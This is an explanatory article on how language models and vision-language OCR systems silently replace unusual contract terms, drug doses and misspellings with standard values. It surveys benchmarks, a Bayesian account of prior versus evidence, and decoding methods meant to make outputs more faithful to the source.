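# How AI summaries and transcripts turn unusual legal and medical details into standard ones

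## What it means for a summary to make an unusual detail standard

Lawyers and clinicians use language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to summarize contracts and patient records and to transcribe scanned pages and recorded conversations. One error that can result is normalization, in which the output replaces an unusual detail in the source with its usual form. The replacement looks plausible, often more so than the original, and readers can detect an undisclosed change only by comparing the output with the source.

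In one invented example, a supply contract lets the customer terminate if the supplier fails to fix a breach within 10 business days of written notice, but a model's summary gives the period as 30 days. In another, a clinic letter records that a patient with chronic pain takes naltrexone 4.5 mg once a day, but the summary lists the dose as 50 mg.

Each substitute is a common value in its field. Lawyers call the time allowed for fixing a breach a cure period, and 30 days is a common choice. *Notice & Opportunity to Cure Unauthorized Use*, Samberg's guide for universities that license material from publishers, uses 30 days as its example, and Idaho's *Cure Notice Process* marks it as the standard. For naltrexone, the usual daily tablet for alcohol or opioid use disorder is 50 mg, according to *Low-Dose Naltrexone in Chronic Pain Management*. The low-dose treatment is 0.5 to 4.5 mg a day. It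 has no approved use, and a pharmacy has to prepare it specially.

Both errors would have serious consequences. Ten business days is two weeks, so a supplier who relied on the summary could lose the contract while believing half the time remained. The patient's recorded dose would be eleven times the actual dose and would describe a different treatment, since 50 mg blocks the opioid receptors almost completely and continuously, whereas the low dose blocks them partially and for a few hours. A later clinician might wrongly infer that the patient had an addiction.

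### How a model produces a summary

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the document, the user's instruction and the output so far, then picks one and adds it to the output. Training on a very large body of text shapes those probabilities, so the figure that follows "a cure period of" depends on both the contract supplied and the many contracts in the training data. The model has no separate step for copying numbers, so if the contract's cure period is 10 days, the same calculation can produce the correct 10 or an incorrect 30.

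A model transcribing a document must reproduce every word in order, including misspellings. When summarizing, it can select and rephrase, but whatever it keeps must still match the source. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, treat matching the source as the whole aim of such tasks: a tool that extracts facts from clinical notes should preserve the symptoms a patient reported even where they conflict with medical knowledge.

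That aim is faithfulness, which means that the output agrees with the source, whether or not the source is true. Factuality means that the output agrees with the world, whatever the source contains. Summaries often fail at both. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary in which the regulator rejected it. But if the article had wrongly dated the approval to 2018 and the summary had silently changed the year to 2019, the summary would have been more factual but less faithful.

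Normalization tends to produce claims that are generally true but contradict the source. The statement that naltrexone comes as a 50 mg daily dose is true of the drug in general but false of this patient, so checking the summary against medical references would not reveal the error. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) separates the question of whether a claim c is true in the world from whether a reference text R supports c, contradicts it (R ⊨ ¬c), or does neither. Both opening examples contradict their sources, but a reader who has only the summary would not notice.

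### Defaults and atypical terms

A default is the value or wording that a reader of many similar documents would expect. Contract lawyers use "default rule" differently, for a term that the law supplies when the parties are silent. An atypical term is a clause, dose or finding that departs from the default on purpose. For example, the review *Therapeutic Uses and Efficacy of Low-Dose Naltrexone* lists a study of gastrointestinal patients in which the dose was 2.5 mg once a day for diarrhea, 2.5 mg twice a day for constipation and 4.5 mg a day for inflammatory bowel disease. Because these doses vary by condition, they are not errors for the usual 50 mg.

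The default depends on the family of documents. The State of Montana's *Cure Notice (Sample)* leaves the cure period blank and notes that it is usually ten business days. Among Montana's notices, then, the 10 business days in the opening example would be standard, and 30 days would be the unusual term that a summary might change. Anyone measuring normalization has to choose the default before looking at the outputs, because afterwards it is easy to find some family of documents in which the wrong answer is normal.

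### Other errors that resemble normalization

A summary can go wrong on the same clause in several ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

Omission leaves the detail out without putting a standard one in its place. *LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026), an audit of how models extract contract clauses, describes a non-compete clause that loses its limit of "within 50 miles". Without that limit, the clause is broader than what the parties agreed.

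Invention adds something that has no counterpart in the source. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial AI scribes, programs that record a consultation and draft the clinical note. In one telephone consultation, the clinician said that an examination would normally come next but was impossible. The note still contained a physical-examination section describing the rash.

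Invention and normalization can be hard to tell apart, because invented material often takes a standard form. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) reports that models commonly use stock phrases such as "no known drug allergies" when they rewrite patients' own accounts as clinical case descriptions. The phrase is an invention if the patient never mentioned allergies, but it is normalization if the patient described a reaction to penicillin, because it then replaces a detail in the source.

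Random misreading can turn a 10 on a smudged scan into 16. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) separate such errors from normalization. They print pages with deliberately altered words and sort each wrong transcription by what it resembles. An output that restores the ordinary word, such as "problem" for the printed "prbolem", counts as rewritten. Any other output within two character edits of the printed string counts as a near miss, the kind of error any scanning software makes. The remaining errors resemble the printed word more loosely or not at all.

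A disclosed correction keeps the source's value visible and adds a comment, such as "4.5 mg as written; the usual tablet is 50 mg, please confirm". A silent change alters the value without any sign that it was altered.

"Normalization" is also an established term for changes of style. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had three models rewrite 300 personal stories and found that all three shifted thirteen stylistic markers in the same direction, with fewer contractions and first-person pronouns. Such a shift can leave every fact intact, whereas the concern with contracts and clinical notes is that the terms themselves change. Still, van Nuenen's result suggests that models from different companies can share a tendency toward the standard form.

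### Why the direction of errors matters

A single altered figure is weak evidence that a model replaces unusual details with standard ones, because a model that simply makes mistakes will sometimes produce the standard figure by chance. The 30 in the contract summary, for example, might have come from a payment clause two pages later. Lee and colleagues examined one model closely and found that when it gave a word unrelated to the one on the page, the word usually came from elsewhere in the same document.

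So errors count as normalization only if changes toward the default outnumber changes away from it. Zahraei and colleagues make a similar comparison for a related problem. They wrote 940 pairs of short documents, identical except that one version makes a claim consistent with what models have learned and the other makes a conflicting claim. Pairs in which a model handles both versions alike can't show the direction of its errors, so the test uses only those in which it was faithful to one version and not the other. For the model with the smallest gap, 70 of these pairs were faithful only to the consistent claim and 35 only to the conflicting one. If content made no difference, the split should be about even, and chance would produce one this uneven about once in 1,100 trials. Their documents contain false or socially sensitive claims, not unusual contract terms or doses, so only the counting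 method carries over.

### The paired test

The equivalent test for documents has the model summarize two versions of the same contract or clinical note that differ only in the term of interest. One version has the default term, such as 30 days, and the other has an atypical term, such as 10 business days. Repeating this over many pairs gives the error rate on the default versions, the error rate on the atypical versions, and the share of errors on the atypical versions in which the summary states the default term instead.

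The closest worked model is a study that uses pictures. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of images. The second image in each pair shows a familiar subject with the wrong number of parts, such as a rabbit with four ears. They asked 16 vision-language models, which take images as well as text, to count the parts.

| Quantity | Result in CounterCount |
|---|---|
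| Error rate on usual images | 8.4% |
| Error rate on atypical images | 50.5% |
| Share of errors on atypical images that gave the usual count | 77% |

Each figure rules out a different explanation. The first shows that the models can do the task, or at least appear to. The second shows that they fail on atypical images. These were not noticeably harder for people to see, since people scored 97.5% on them and 98.9% on the usual ones. The third rules out plain miscounting, which would have scattered the answers.

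The test of direction uses all three quantities to compare changes toward the default with changes away from it. Every wrong answer on a default version is a change away, and these occur in 8.4 of every hundred default images. The rate of changes toward the default is the error rate on atypical versions multiplied by the share of those errors that land on the default, here 50.5% × 77%, or about 39 in every hundred atypical images. By contrast, a careless model might get 5% of cure periods wrong in both versions, with one in five of its errors on the atypical version happening to be the default 30 days. It would make one change toward the default for every five away from it, which should not be called normalization.

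Testing only ordinary documents would miss the problem, because a model that guesses the usual value gives the same answer as one that reads the page. In CounterCount, Claude Sonnet 5 had the best score on usual images, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on atypical ones. Gemma-4-31B, a smaller open model, scored 64.6% on the atypical images.

Published figures use different denominators, so they need careful comparison. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) reports a "bias rate" of 75.70%, the share of all answers that matched the familiar answer, on images such as a three-stripe sports logo with a fourth stripe added. The equivalent share in CounterCount is 39.1%. CounterCount's 77% figure is a share of errors only.

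These rates don't transfer to contracts or medical notes, where the figure is written down and doesn't have to be counted. Audits of documents often don't measure the third quantity. Yadav and Gurugubelli attribute numeric errors in contract extraction to what models have learned about common liability caps, and their system checks whether a figure is in the text or has been replaced by a common value. But their error labels record only the type of mistake and whether it dropped or added a condition. They don't count how many of the wrong figures were the usual ones, so their explanation is reasonable but untested.

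### Why the departures carry the meaning

Much of a commercial contract is predictable. In *Generative Gap Filling*, law professors Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked people and language models to predict it from the rest. The models were right 88% of the time, compared with 59% for practicing lawyers. The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but were right about 60% of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual.

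The models in that experiment could not see the term, so the 60% does not measure how summaries treat a visible term. It does show that a summary is most useful for unusual terms, since a reader who knows the trade could have guessed most of the ordinary ones without opening the document. The terms nobody could guess are the ones the parties bargained over, perhaps accepting a worse price to get a shorter cure period. A summary that replaces one of these with the usual value removes the information the reader needed from it. Clinical records work similarly. A prescriber who departs from the usual dose generally does so because of something about the patient, and the next prescriber depends on the record to learn of it.

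Some unusual details are mistakes, and correcting them can help. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), a benchmark of contract defects, cites an American case, *Fetch Interactive Television v. Touchstream Technologies*, in which the contract gave a cure period of "fifteen (30)" days. One of the numbers must be wrong. A summary that gives only 30 days may well be right, but the parties or a court should decide which number applies, and a reader of the summary wouldn't know that the contract gave two.

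Readers also cannot assume that a model corrects by a consistent rule. In transcriptions of historical Uruguayan documents, *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) found that one model corrected the misspelling *avejas* (for *abejas*, bees) but left *permamentes* (for *permanentes*) unchanged. Editors of ancient texts have long faced the same difficulty with human copyists, who tended to replace strange words with familiar ones, so they give extra weight to the stranger reading when manuscripts disagree. When editors correct a text themselves, they mark the correction so that readers can judge it.

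## How a model weighs the text against what it expects

The clinic letter in the opening example gives a naltrexone dose of 4.5 mg, but 50 mg is probably far more common in the model's training text. Both the letter and the training text affect the dose the model writes in its summary. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how these two influences combine and when the model will write the usual dose instead of the one in the letter.

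### Expectation and evidence as odds

The rule is simplest when it compares two candidates:

odds after reading = odds before reading × strength of the evidence

The odds before reading express the prior, which is what the model expects before it sees the document. The strength of the evidence is the probability of the marks on the page if the letter gave 4.5 mg, divided by their probability if it gave 50 mg. Suppose 99 of every 100 letters about naltrexone give 50 mg and one gives 4.5 mg. These numbers and those in the table are invented.

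| Legibility of the dose | Evidence for 4.5 mg | Odds for 4.5 mg after reading | Probability of 4.5 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear print | 10,000 to 1 | 10,000 to 99 | 99% |
| Break-even point | 99 to 1 | 99 to 99 | 50% |
| Smudged scan | 20 to 1 | 20 to 99 | 17% |

The smudged scan is still evidence for the correct, lower dose, but it is too weak to overcome a prior of 99 to 1 in favor of 50 mg. A reader who always chose the more probable dose would write 50 mg for every letter this badly smudged. That would be correct for 99 letters in 100, but every patient on the low dose would have the wrong dose recorded.

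In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) apply the same reasoning to language models in general. They argue that training on next-word prediction should make a model behave as if it calculated a prior and multiplied it by the evidence, but they don't claim that it explicitly does so. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this a computational-level analysis, meaning one that starts from the problem a system has to solve and doesn't specify how the system solves it.

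A model's prior may still affect its output even when the source contains a clearly typed 4.5. McCoy and colleagues argue that a neural network estimates the evidence imperfectly, so some probability stays on wrong outputs even when the input allows only one correct output. Experiments are needed to measure how much.

### Probability effects in simple text tasks

"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tasks with exactly one right answer. One task was decoding rot-13, a cipher that shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable string of words. It also had to put reversed lists of words back in order, and got 97% right for ordinary sentences and 53% for improbable ones.

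To test whether the errors favored likely words, the researchers took ordinary sentences and changed one word in each to a similar but unlikely one. One coded message contained the phrase "a very beige responsibility", which GPT-4 decoded as "a very big responsibility". Both models produced the expected word more often than the actual one. On a rarer cipher with a shift of 10 places, GPT-4's answers bore little relation to the message and were often famous quotations. As with the smudged scan, the model's output depended more on the prior when it could extract less from the input.

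Training a model to reason reduced the effect but did not remove it. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem before answering. The model decoded 92% of the most probable messages and 47% of the least probable.

A cipher leaves the model uncertain of the answer, whereas a typed dose only has to be copied. Newer work suggests that improbable content alone does little harm to copying. According to *Copying Under Repetition* (2026), leading models accurately copy random strings, which are the hardest to predict, but fail on repetitive ones. When given 300 identical characters to copy, Qwen3.5 sometimes wrote too many, too few or none at all.

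Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, found similar failures in GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In their explanation, a model copies by finding an earlier place where the text matches what it has just written, then continuing from there. If several places match, it may continue from the wrong one.

Contracts also repeat phrases. A supply contract might use "within 30 days of written notice" in four clauses and "within 10 business days of written notice" in one, and a model could replace the 10 business days with the 30 days from a neighboring clause. This is only a possibility, because Wen and colleagues used far more repetitive text than any contract. A paired test can rule it out if the default value appears nowhere else in the document.

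### Altered doses in ClashEval

An older benchmark, *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), is closer to the naltrexone case. It has 1,294 questions on six subjects, including 249 about drug doses. Each question came with a document containing the answer, and the researchers altered that answer. They multiplied doses by ten factors, from 0.1 to 10, and compared six models' answers with and without the document.

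One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation. The correct answer was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg when it had no document. With a document, GPT-4o repeated the figure given there if it was 30 or 45 mg, but still answered 20 mg if it was 3, 12 or 300 mg.

In the full results too, models followed the document less often as its value moved further from their own answer. They also did so less often when they had given their own answer a high probability. Each rise of 10 percentage points in that probability cut the rate of following the document by 4.5 points where the effect was strongest and by about 1 point where it was weakest. Both patterns fit the odds calculation, because an implausible figure has a low prior and a confident answer has a high one.

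The naltrexone dose of 4.5 mg is 0.09 times the usual 50 mg, a slightly larger reduction than any in the benchmark. The cure period of 10 business days is about half the usual 30 days. If the same pattern held for summaries, the dose would be more likely than the cure period to be changed to the standard figure.

The rates Wu and colleagues measured don't carry over to summaries, because their questions were about the world, not the document. They were mainly worried that models relied too much on altered documents, whereas in a summary the error would be keeping the model's own answer. When GPT-4o's own answer was correct and the document was wrong, it followed the document 61% of the time and kept its own answer 33% of the time. Claude Opus kept its own answer 59% of the time.

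When the document was correct and the model's own answer was wrong, both models kept their own answer only about 4% of the time. A likely reason is that true values tend to be plausible and models are less confident when they are wrong. An atypical term is genuine but looks implausible, so neither condition quite represents it.

### How copying and stored knowledge compete inside the model

Current language models pass text through a stack of layers, each of which adds to a running total for every token. Attention heads and feed-forward layers make most of these additions. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and some, called copying heads, mainly carry a token forward so that the model can repeat it. Feed-forward layers process one position at a time and appear to hold much of what the model learned in training. The model converts the final total into probabilities for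 the next token.

This addition resembles the odds calculation done in base-10 logarithms, where multiplication becomes addition. Clear print adds about 4 in favor of 4.5 mg and the prior subtracts about 2, which leaves 2, or odds of about 100 to 1 in favor of 4.5 mg. In this picture, the copying heads supply most of the evidence and the feed-forward layers supply most of the prior.

In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) looked for this competition in Llama-2-7B, a small open model. They used answers that people had already checked for statements the supplied documents contradicted or did not support. In the faulty answers, 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads made less use of the document, and the later feed-forward layers shifted the output more.

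The researchers tested for cause by disrupting the copying heads and amplifying the later feed-forward layers. Each change reduced the probability of faithful answers more than the same change to other components did. The heads had usually found the relevant passage, but the model lost the information in later steps.

So a model can "read" the 10 in a cure period and still not write it. But the study is limited as an explanation of normalization. It covers one old model, whose faulty answers include inventions as well as contradictions, and Sun and colleagues did not check whether the wrong values were the usual ones.

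### When the document wins

Experiments in which a document contradicts what a model expects have given very different results. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) contrasts a 2021 study, in which models ignored the document about 47% of the time, with a later one, in which they followed it about 96% of the time. The 2021 study replaced a single name and left the rest of the passage consistent with the original answer. The later study used fluent passages that supported the new answer throughout.

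He argues that results also depend on which of three situations, or regimes, the model is in. In the first, the model sees a document without having stated an answer. In the second, it has committed to an answer before seeing the document. In the third, the instructions tell it which source to use. He tested five models on questions about obscure and well-known facts, pairing each question with a one-sentence document that gave a wrong answer. The table shows how often three of the models followed the document.

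| Situation | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document alone, obscure fact | 99.3% | 100% | 94.7% |
| Document alone, well-known fact | 98.7% | 98.7% | 72.0% |
| Model answered first, obscure fact | 94.6% | 95.3% | 84.6% |
| Model answered first, well-known fact | 71.0% | 71.7% | 53.8% |
| Instruction to use only the document | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction to use its own knowledge | 6.1% | 7.6% | 50.6% |

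The instruction had the largest effect on whether the models followed the document. Changing only the instruction moved GPT-5.5 from always following the document to almost never following it. The fact's prominence had little effect on GPT-5.5 or Claude until they had committed to an answer.

A request to summarize a contract most resembles the "document alone" rows, and the prompt can also instruct the model to use only the document. Based on these figures, a strong model should report a legible cure period correctly nearly every time. Errors would be more likely if the model had told the user earlier in the conversation that cure periods are usually 30 days.

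These predictions go well beyond the data, because the questions mostly concerned films, books and similar works, and each one pointed directly at the altered fact. A model summarizing a 40-page contract has no question directing it to the unusual detail.

### Medical evidence that models accepted at face value

*Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence against a strong pull toward what a model expects. Its dataset, MedCounterFact, starts from 203 questions about whether one medical treatment worked better than another, each paired with reports of the clinical trials that answered it. The researchers replaced the treatment throughout the question and reports with one of four substitutes: a nonsense word such as "blirbex", an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic or illegal substance such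 as mustard gas or heroin. After a few exclusions, this gave 809 test items.

The researchers put these questions to nine models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models. An answer counted as following the evidence if it matched the experts' conclusion about the original treatment. The models could also answer that the result was uncertain.

Without the trial reports, the models were more often uncertain about the substitutes than about the real treatments. With the reports, they answered about the same way for both, even when the substitute was heroin. A prompt urging skepticism helped only slightly. Even with that prompt, replacing the real treatment with a substitute raised each model's share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and neither did one trained on medical text.

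The models' written reasoning seldom showed any doubt. For toxic substances, up to 80% of responses contained no sign that anything was odd. In some others, the model explained the oddity away. One response took "SIM card" to mean a "flat, possibly absorbable or minimal space-occupying material", as if it were a surgical implant. It kept the term but gave it a more ordinary meaning. The study's scores don't count this as an error, although a summary that reinterpreted a contract term in this way would mislead its reader.

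In one case study, Mo and colleagues tracked how a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, internally represented the word "toaster" as it read altered trial reports. At the first mention, the representation still resembled that of an ordinary object, but after about six mentions it resembled that of a medical treatment. Repetition alone cannot explain the full change, because scattering the word through randomly chosen sentences from other trials did not produce it.

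### Why the results differ

It is puzzling that models would accept heroin as a treatment but reject an unusual dose of olanzapine. Several differences between the experiments could explain this, though none of the studies isolates them.

MedCounterFact repeated the altered detail consistently, whereas a contract may state its cure period only once. Repetition adds evidence. If the naltrexone letter gave the dose twice, and each mention independently favored 4.5 mg by 20 to 1, together they would favor it by 400 to 1. The probability of 4.5 mg would then be 80%, up from 17% with one mention. But repetition can't be necessary, since Jeripity Venkata found that the strongest models nearly always followed a single sentence. Repetition probably matters more for blurred text, long documents or weaker models.

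Consistency within the document may matter as well as the number of mentions. A paired test that changes one figure should also change whatever depends on it, such as a worked example or a deadline in a schedule. Otherwise those details still support the default, and the test may overstate how often models normalize genuine atypical terms.

MedCounterFact also differs from summarization in the form of the answer. Its questions named the substitute and asked only whether the outcome was higher, lower or no different, so a model could answer correctly without producing an unexpected word. A summary has to state the figure 4.5, and the cipher experiments found that models tend to make mistakes when the correct output is improbable. To write an open summary, the model also has to notice the dose without a question pointing to it.

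I find the nature of the prior the most convincing difference.

Normalization needs a specific default to move toward, and MedCounterFact mostly lacks one. A model may rate heroin as an implausible treatment but have no particular replacement for it, because the trial reports no longer name the original. Its expectations are spread over many alternatives, each with a low probability. For naltrexone, by contrast, one rival dose has nearly all of the prior probability. Standard contract terms are similar, since models can often predict them without seeing them.

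A different kind of task produced the opposite failure. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 a premise and asked a yes-or-no question that required combining it with ordinary knowledge. One premise was that excessive rain causes deserts to expand, and the question was whether excessive rain promotes cactus growth. Accuracy was at least 90% when the premise agreed with common knowledge, but close to the 50% expected from guessing when the premise contradicted common knowledge.

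Working out the consequences of a cure period requires such a combination, but restating the period does not. A summary might therefore give the period correctly as 10 business days, then calculate the deadline for fixing the breach as if the period were 30.

### Decoding rules that favor the document

If the prior is too strong, one remedy is to reduce its weight while the model generates text. *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023) proposes context-aware decoding, which compares the model's probabilities for the next token with and without the document:

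adjusted p(y) ∝ p(y | c, x) × [p(y | c, x) ÷ p(y | x)]^α

Here y is a candidate token, c is the document, and x is the request plus the output so far. The symbol ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to one. The fraction in brackets is large for tokens that the document made more likely, and α sets how much weight the fraction gets. At α = 0 the model generates text as usual.

On the smudged scan, the document raises the odds of 4.5 mg by a factor of 20, from 1:99 to 20:99. Setting α = 1 applies that factor again, which gives odds of 400:99, or a probability of 80%. With α = 0.5, the probability is 47%. In effect, the method counts the evidence 1 + α times and the prior once.

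The method amplifies misleading evidence in the same way. If a letter gave 50 mg but a blot made the evidence favor 4.5 mg by 20 to 1, setting α = 1 would produce 4.5 mg with the same 80% probability. The method reduces errors that replace an unusual value with the default, but increases errors that replace the default with an unusual value.

A later variant, AdaCAD, adjusts α automatically. It measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and gives the document more weight when the difference is larger.

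### Why no fixed rule of trust works everywhere

Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, argue that no such rule can suit every setting. They give a system one point for a correct answer, minus one for a wrong answer, and zero for declining to answer. Under this scoring, a system should answer only if its best candidate is more than 50% likely to be correct (Proposition 1).

Proposition 2 concerns π, the share of documents whose answer is right. A rule that ignores π has an average score of

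S(π) = π × S(1) + (1 − π) × S(0)

where S(1) is its score on right documents and S(0) its score on wrong ones. Plotted against π, this is a straight line. A system that always repeats the document, for example, scores +1 when every document is right, −1 when every document is wrong, and 0 when half are. Someone who knew π could choose the best rule for each value, so the best possible score follows the upper edge of all the lines. A fixed rule falls below that edge wherever another rule does better.

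Proposition 3 explains why AdaCAD's adjustment doesn't solve the problem. The divergence can reveal that the document and the model disagree, but it is the same whichever one is right.

To test this, the researchers built GRACE, a benchmark that keeps each question fixed and changes only the accompanying facts. They scored each method by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, AdaCAD scored highest of any method when the facts were right, at 66.8 against 55.7 for ordinary reading. When the facts were wrong but the model could answer correctly without them, AdaCAD gave a wrong answer 70% of the time, compared with 48% for context-aware decoding and 20% for ordinary reading. AdaCAD's average weight was almost the same whether the model's own answer was right (0.375) or wrong (0.367).

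The remaining propositions describe a system that takes π as a setting. Proposition 4 gives how confidently the system should state each fact from its own knowledge, based on the chance that the fact is true and the benefits and drawbacks of mentioning it. Proposition 5 gives the correction for a new value of π. If the share of documents that are right rises from 25% to 99%, the correction multiplies the odds of any answer taken from the document by 297. The correction is exact only if the system's probabilities were initially accurate and nothing else has changed.

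With π set to the true share of correct documents, this system beat the best fixed method by 21 to 26 points on Qwen3.5 when that share was between 10% and 50%. The advantage disappeared as the share approached 100%, because following the document was already the best rule.

### When the task is to report the source

That last case applies to summaries. GRACE counts an answer as right if it is true of the world, but a summary is right if it matches the source. The source's value is therefore correct by definition, so π is 1 and the correct rule is to favor the document. A faithful summary of a mistaken letter should repeat the mistake, so the objection that context-aware decoding repeats false documents doesn't apply. The model can mention any error it suspects in a separate comment. Training that rewards a model for correcting false claims may make it less likely to follow this rule.

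Setting π to 1 means fully trusting the source, but the model still has to read it correctly. The prior can legitimately help with a smudged figure, as it does for a human reader. Instructions also help less with this. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, telling two models to transcribe page images exactly, without correcting them, reduced the extra errors on altered text by roughly 30 to 50%.

When a dose is unclear, the choice also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. On the smudged letter, the probability of 50 mg is 83%, so the model would write 50 mg under the 50% threshold in Proposition 1. That threshold assumes a wrong dose does as much harm as a right dose does good. If a wrong dose does k times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold becomes k ÷ (k + 1). When k is 9, the threshold is 90%, so at 83% the better output is a note that the dose is hard to read and may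 be 4.5 mg.

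## Changes made while reading scans and recordings

Contracts often reach a language model as scans, and consultations as recordings. Software has to turn both into text before the model can summarize them. If that software writes 50 mg where the page has 4.5 mg, a faithful summary of the text will repeat the wrong dose, and comparing the summary with the text won't reveal the error.

### How software reads a page

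Traditional optical character recognition (OCR) works from the shapes of letters. A program such as Tesseract or docTR finds each line of text, scores the characters that each part of the line might contain, and outputs the sequence that fits best. Training can teach it that some letters often follow others, but it learns little about which words belong in a sentence. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud et al., 2026) points out that the task also limits how long the program's output can be and which characters it can contain.

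A vision-language model writes a transcript the way it writes a summary, one token at a time. A token is often a whole word, so the model's prior covers words and phrases as well as letters. If a page contains the misspelling "prbolem", the image is strong evidence for that spelling, but in most sentences the prior strongly favors "problem". A traditional OCR program has the same evidence but almost no prior over whole words.

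### Altered words in FaithC4

Lee and colleagues measured the difference with FaithC4, a benchmark of 1,455 single-page documents in English, Chinese and Korean. They took text from the web, altered about 5% of the characters on each page, and printed the result in clear type, so each page, unlike a smudged scan, contains all the evidence a reader needs. The altered text is the correct answer.

The researchers altered words in three ways. They shuffled the letters inside a word, so that "standard" became "sdanartd", swapped letters for similar-looking ones ("stsndord"), or replaced every letter at random ("xkpmewqi"). They ran 15 systems on these pages: eight general-purpose vision-language models, five vision-language models specialized for OCR, and two traditional programs.

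The table shows results for six of the systems on English pages with scrambled words. The fourth column is approximate, and comes from multiplying the second by the third.

| System | Scrambled words transcribed wrongly | Share of those errors that restored the original word | Share of all scrambled words restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract (traditional) | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |
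| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.4% | 24% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.0% | 27% | 0.8% |
| olmOCR-2-7B (specialized) | 4.8% | 59% | 2.8% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 10.4% | 46% | 4.8% |

Lee and colleagues' figures in the third column must be shares of the errors, because the categories leave out correct transcriptions and add up to 100%. The paper describes them as shares of all altered words. olmOCR-2-7B restored 59% of the scrambled words it transcribed incorrectly, or about 3% of all the scrambled words. With about 44 scrambled words on an English page, that is a little over one silent correction per page.

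The systems differ so much that an average would mislead. Gemini-3-Flash is a general-purpose model, yet it restored no scrambled words and made about as few errors as Tesseract. Among the specialized models, restorations made up between 8% and 59% of the errors. Ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal these differences, because Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.5-4B both got 0.35% of words wrong on unaltered pages. A bigger model doesn't reliably help. In two families of Qwen models, the larger versions read clean pages better, but above 4 billion parameters, the accuracy they lost on altered pages showed no steady trend with size.

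Altered words also caused errors in the words around them. On pages with scrambled words, Qwen3.5-4B got 2.2% of the untouched words wrong, about six times its rate on clean pages. Gemini-3-Flash's rate rose only from 0.35% to 0.41%. On a typical 600-word page, Qwen3.5-4B would get about one scrambled word and 12 untouched words wrong, compared with two errors on a clean page. A misspelled name in a contract might likewise make an error more likely in a correctly printed figure nearby, though this result comes from FaithC4 pages, which have dozens of misspellings. The researchers did not report whether the models replaced untouched words with more common ones.

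### Which words a model restores

Lee and colleagues highlighted one word on each of 500 English pages and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read only that word. The model restored 4.9% of the scrambled words (such as "sdanartd" for "standard") and 6.0% of those with lookalike letters. It restored none of the words made of random letters (such as "xkpmewqi"), which fits the idea that normalization needs a specific default to move toward, since random letters don't suggest a particular word.

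The model restored the original spelling of 8 to 10% of scrambled words with four to six letters, 3% of those with seven, and none of the 138 longer ones. Scrambling a long word moves more letters, and the researchers found that it also changed the model's internal representation of the word more. Of the 20 restored words, 19 were in the quarter whose representations had changed least, and they made up nearly a fifth of that quarter. Several of the model's layers gave the altered word more attention than the original, so the model had not simply failed to detect the odd spelling.

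Twenty words is a small sample for establishing a sharp cutoff at eight letters. The task was also harder for the model than ordinary transcription. It copied only 69% of the highlighted scrambled words exactly, but got about 96% of scrambled words right when transcribing whole pages.

Models can also misread strings that have no default, such as product codes, where no code is more usual than another. The researchers also asked models to extract ten-character product codes, such as B0CNSR37BD, from 150 real compliance documents, and scored them from 0 to 100 for finding the right codes and no others. Qwen3-VL-4B scored 35 and Qwen3.5-4B scored 94 when they read the pages directly. When docTR transcribed the pages first and a language model extracted the codes from its text, the score was 96. A misread product code in a contract schedule matters as much as an unusual detail changed to a standard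 one.

### Low error rates on historical pages

The pages in FaithC4 are artificial, but *When Low CER is Not Enough* covers 175 real, unaltered pages, mostly typewritten reports from the archives of the Uruguayan military dictatorship. The researchers compared each system's output with a human transcription to see what the system had changed.

Their main score was the character error rate (CER), which is the number of characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the output, divided by the length of the correct text. By this measure, the vision-language models were clearly better than the traditional programs. The best vision-language model, Qwen 3.6, had a median CER of 1.7% per page, compared with 5.7% for docTR, the best traditional program.

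Some of their remaining errors were much worse than the score suggests. The models replaced people's names with other names and countries with other countries, usually where the page was legible. Some added people to lists of names, which is serious because investigators use the archive to identify victims. The prompt included instructions to preserve the original spelling, including accents and abbreviations, and to mark unreadable text. Most of the models still wrote plausible words for a patch of the page that had no readable text.

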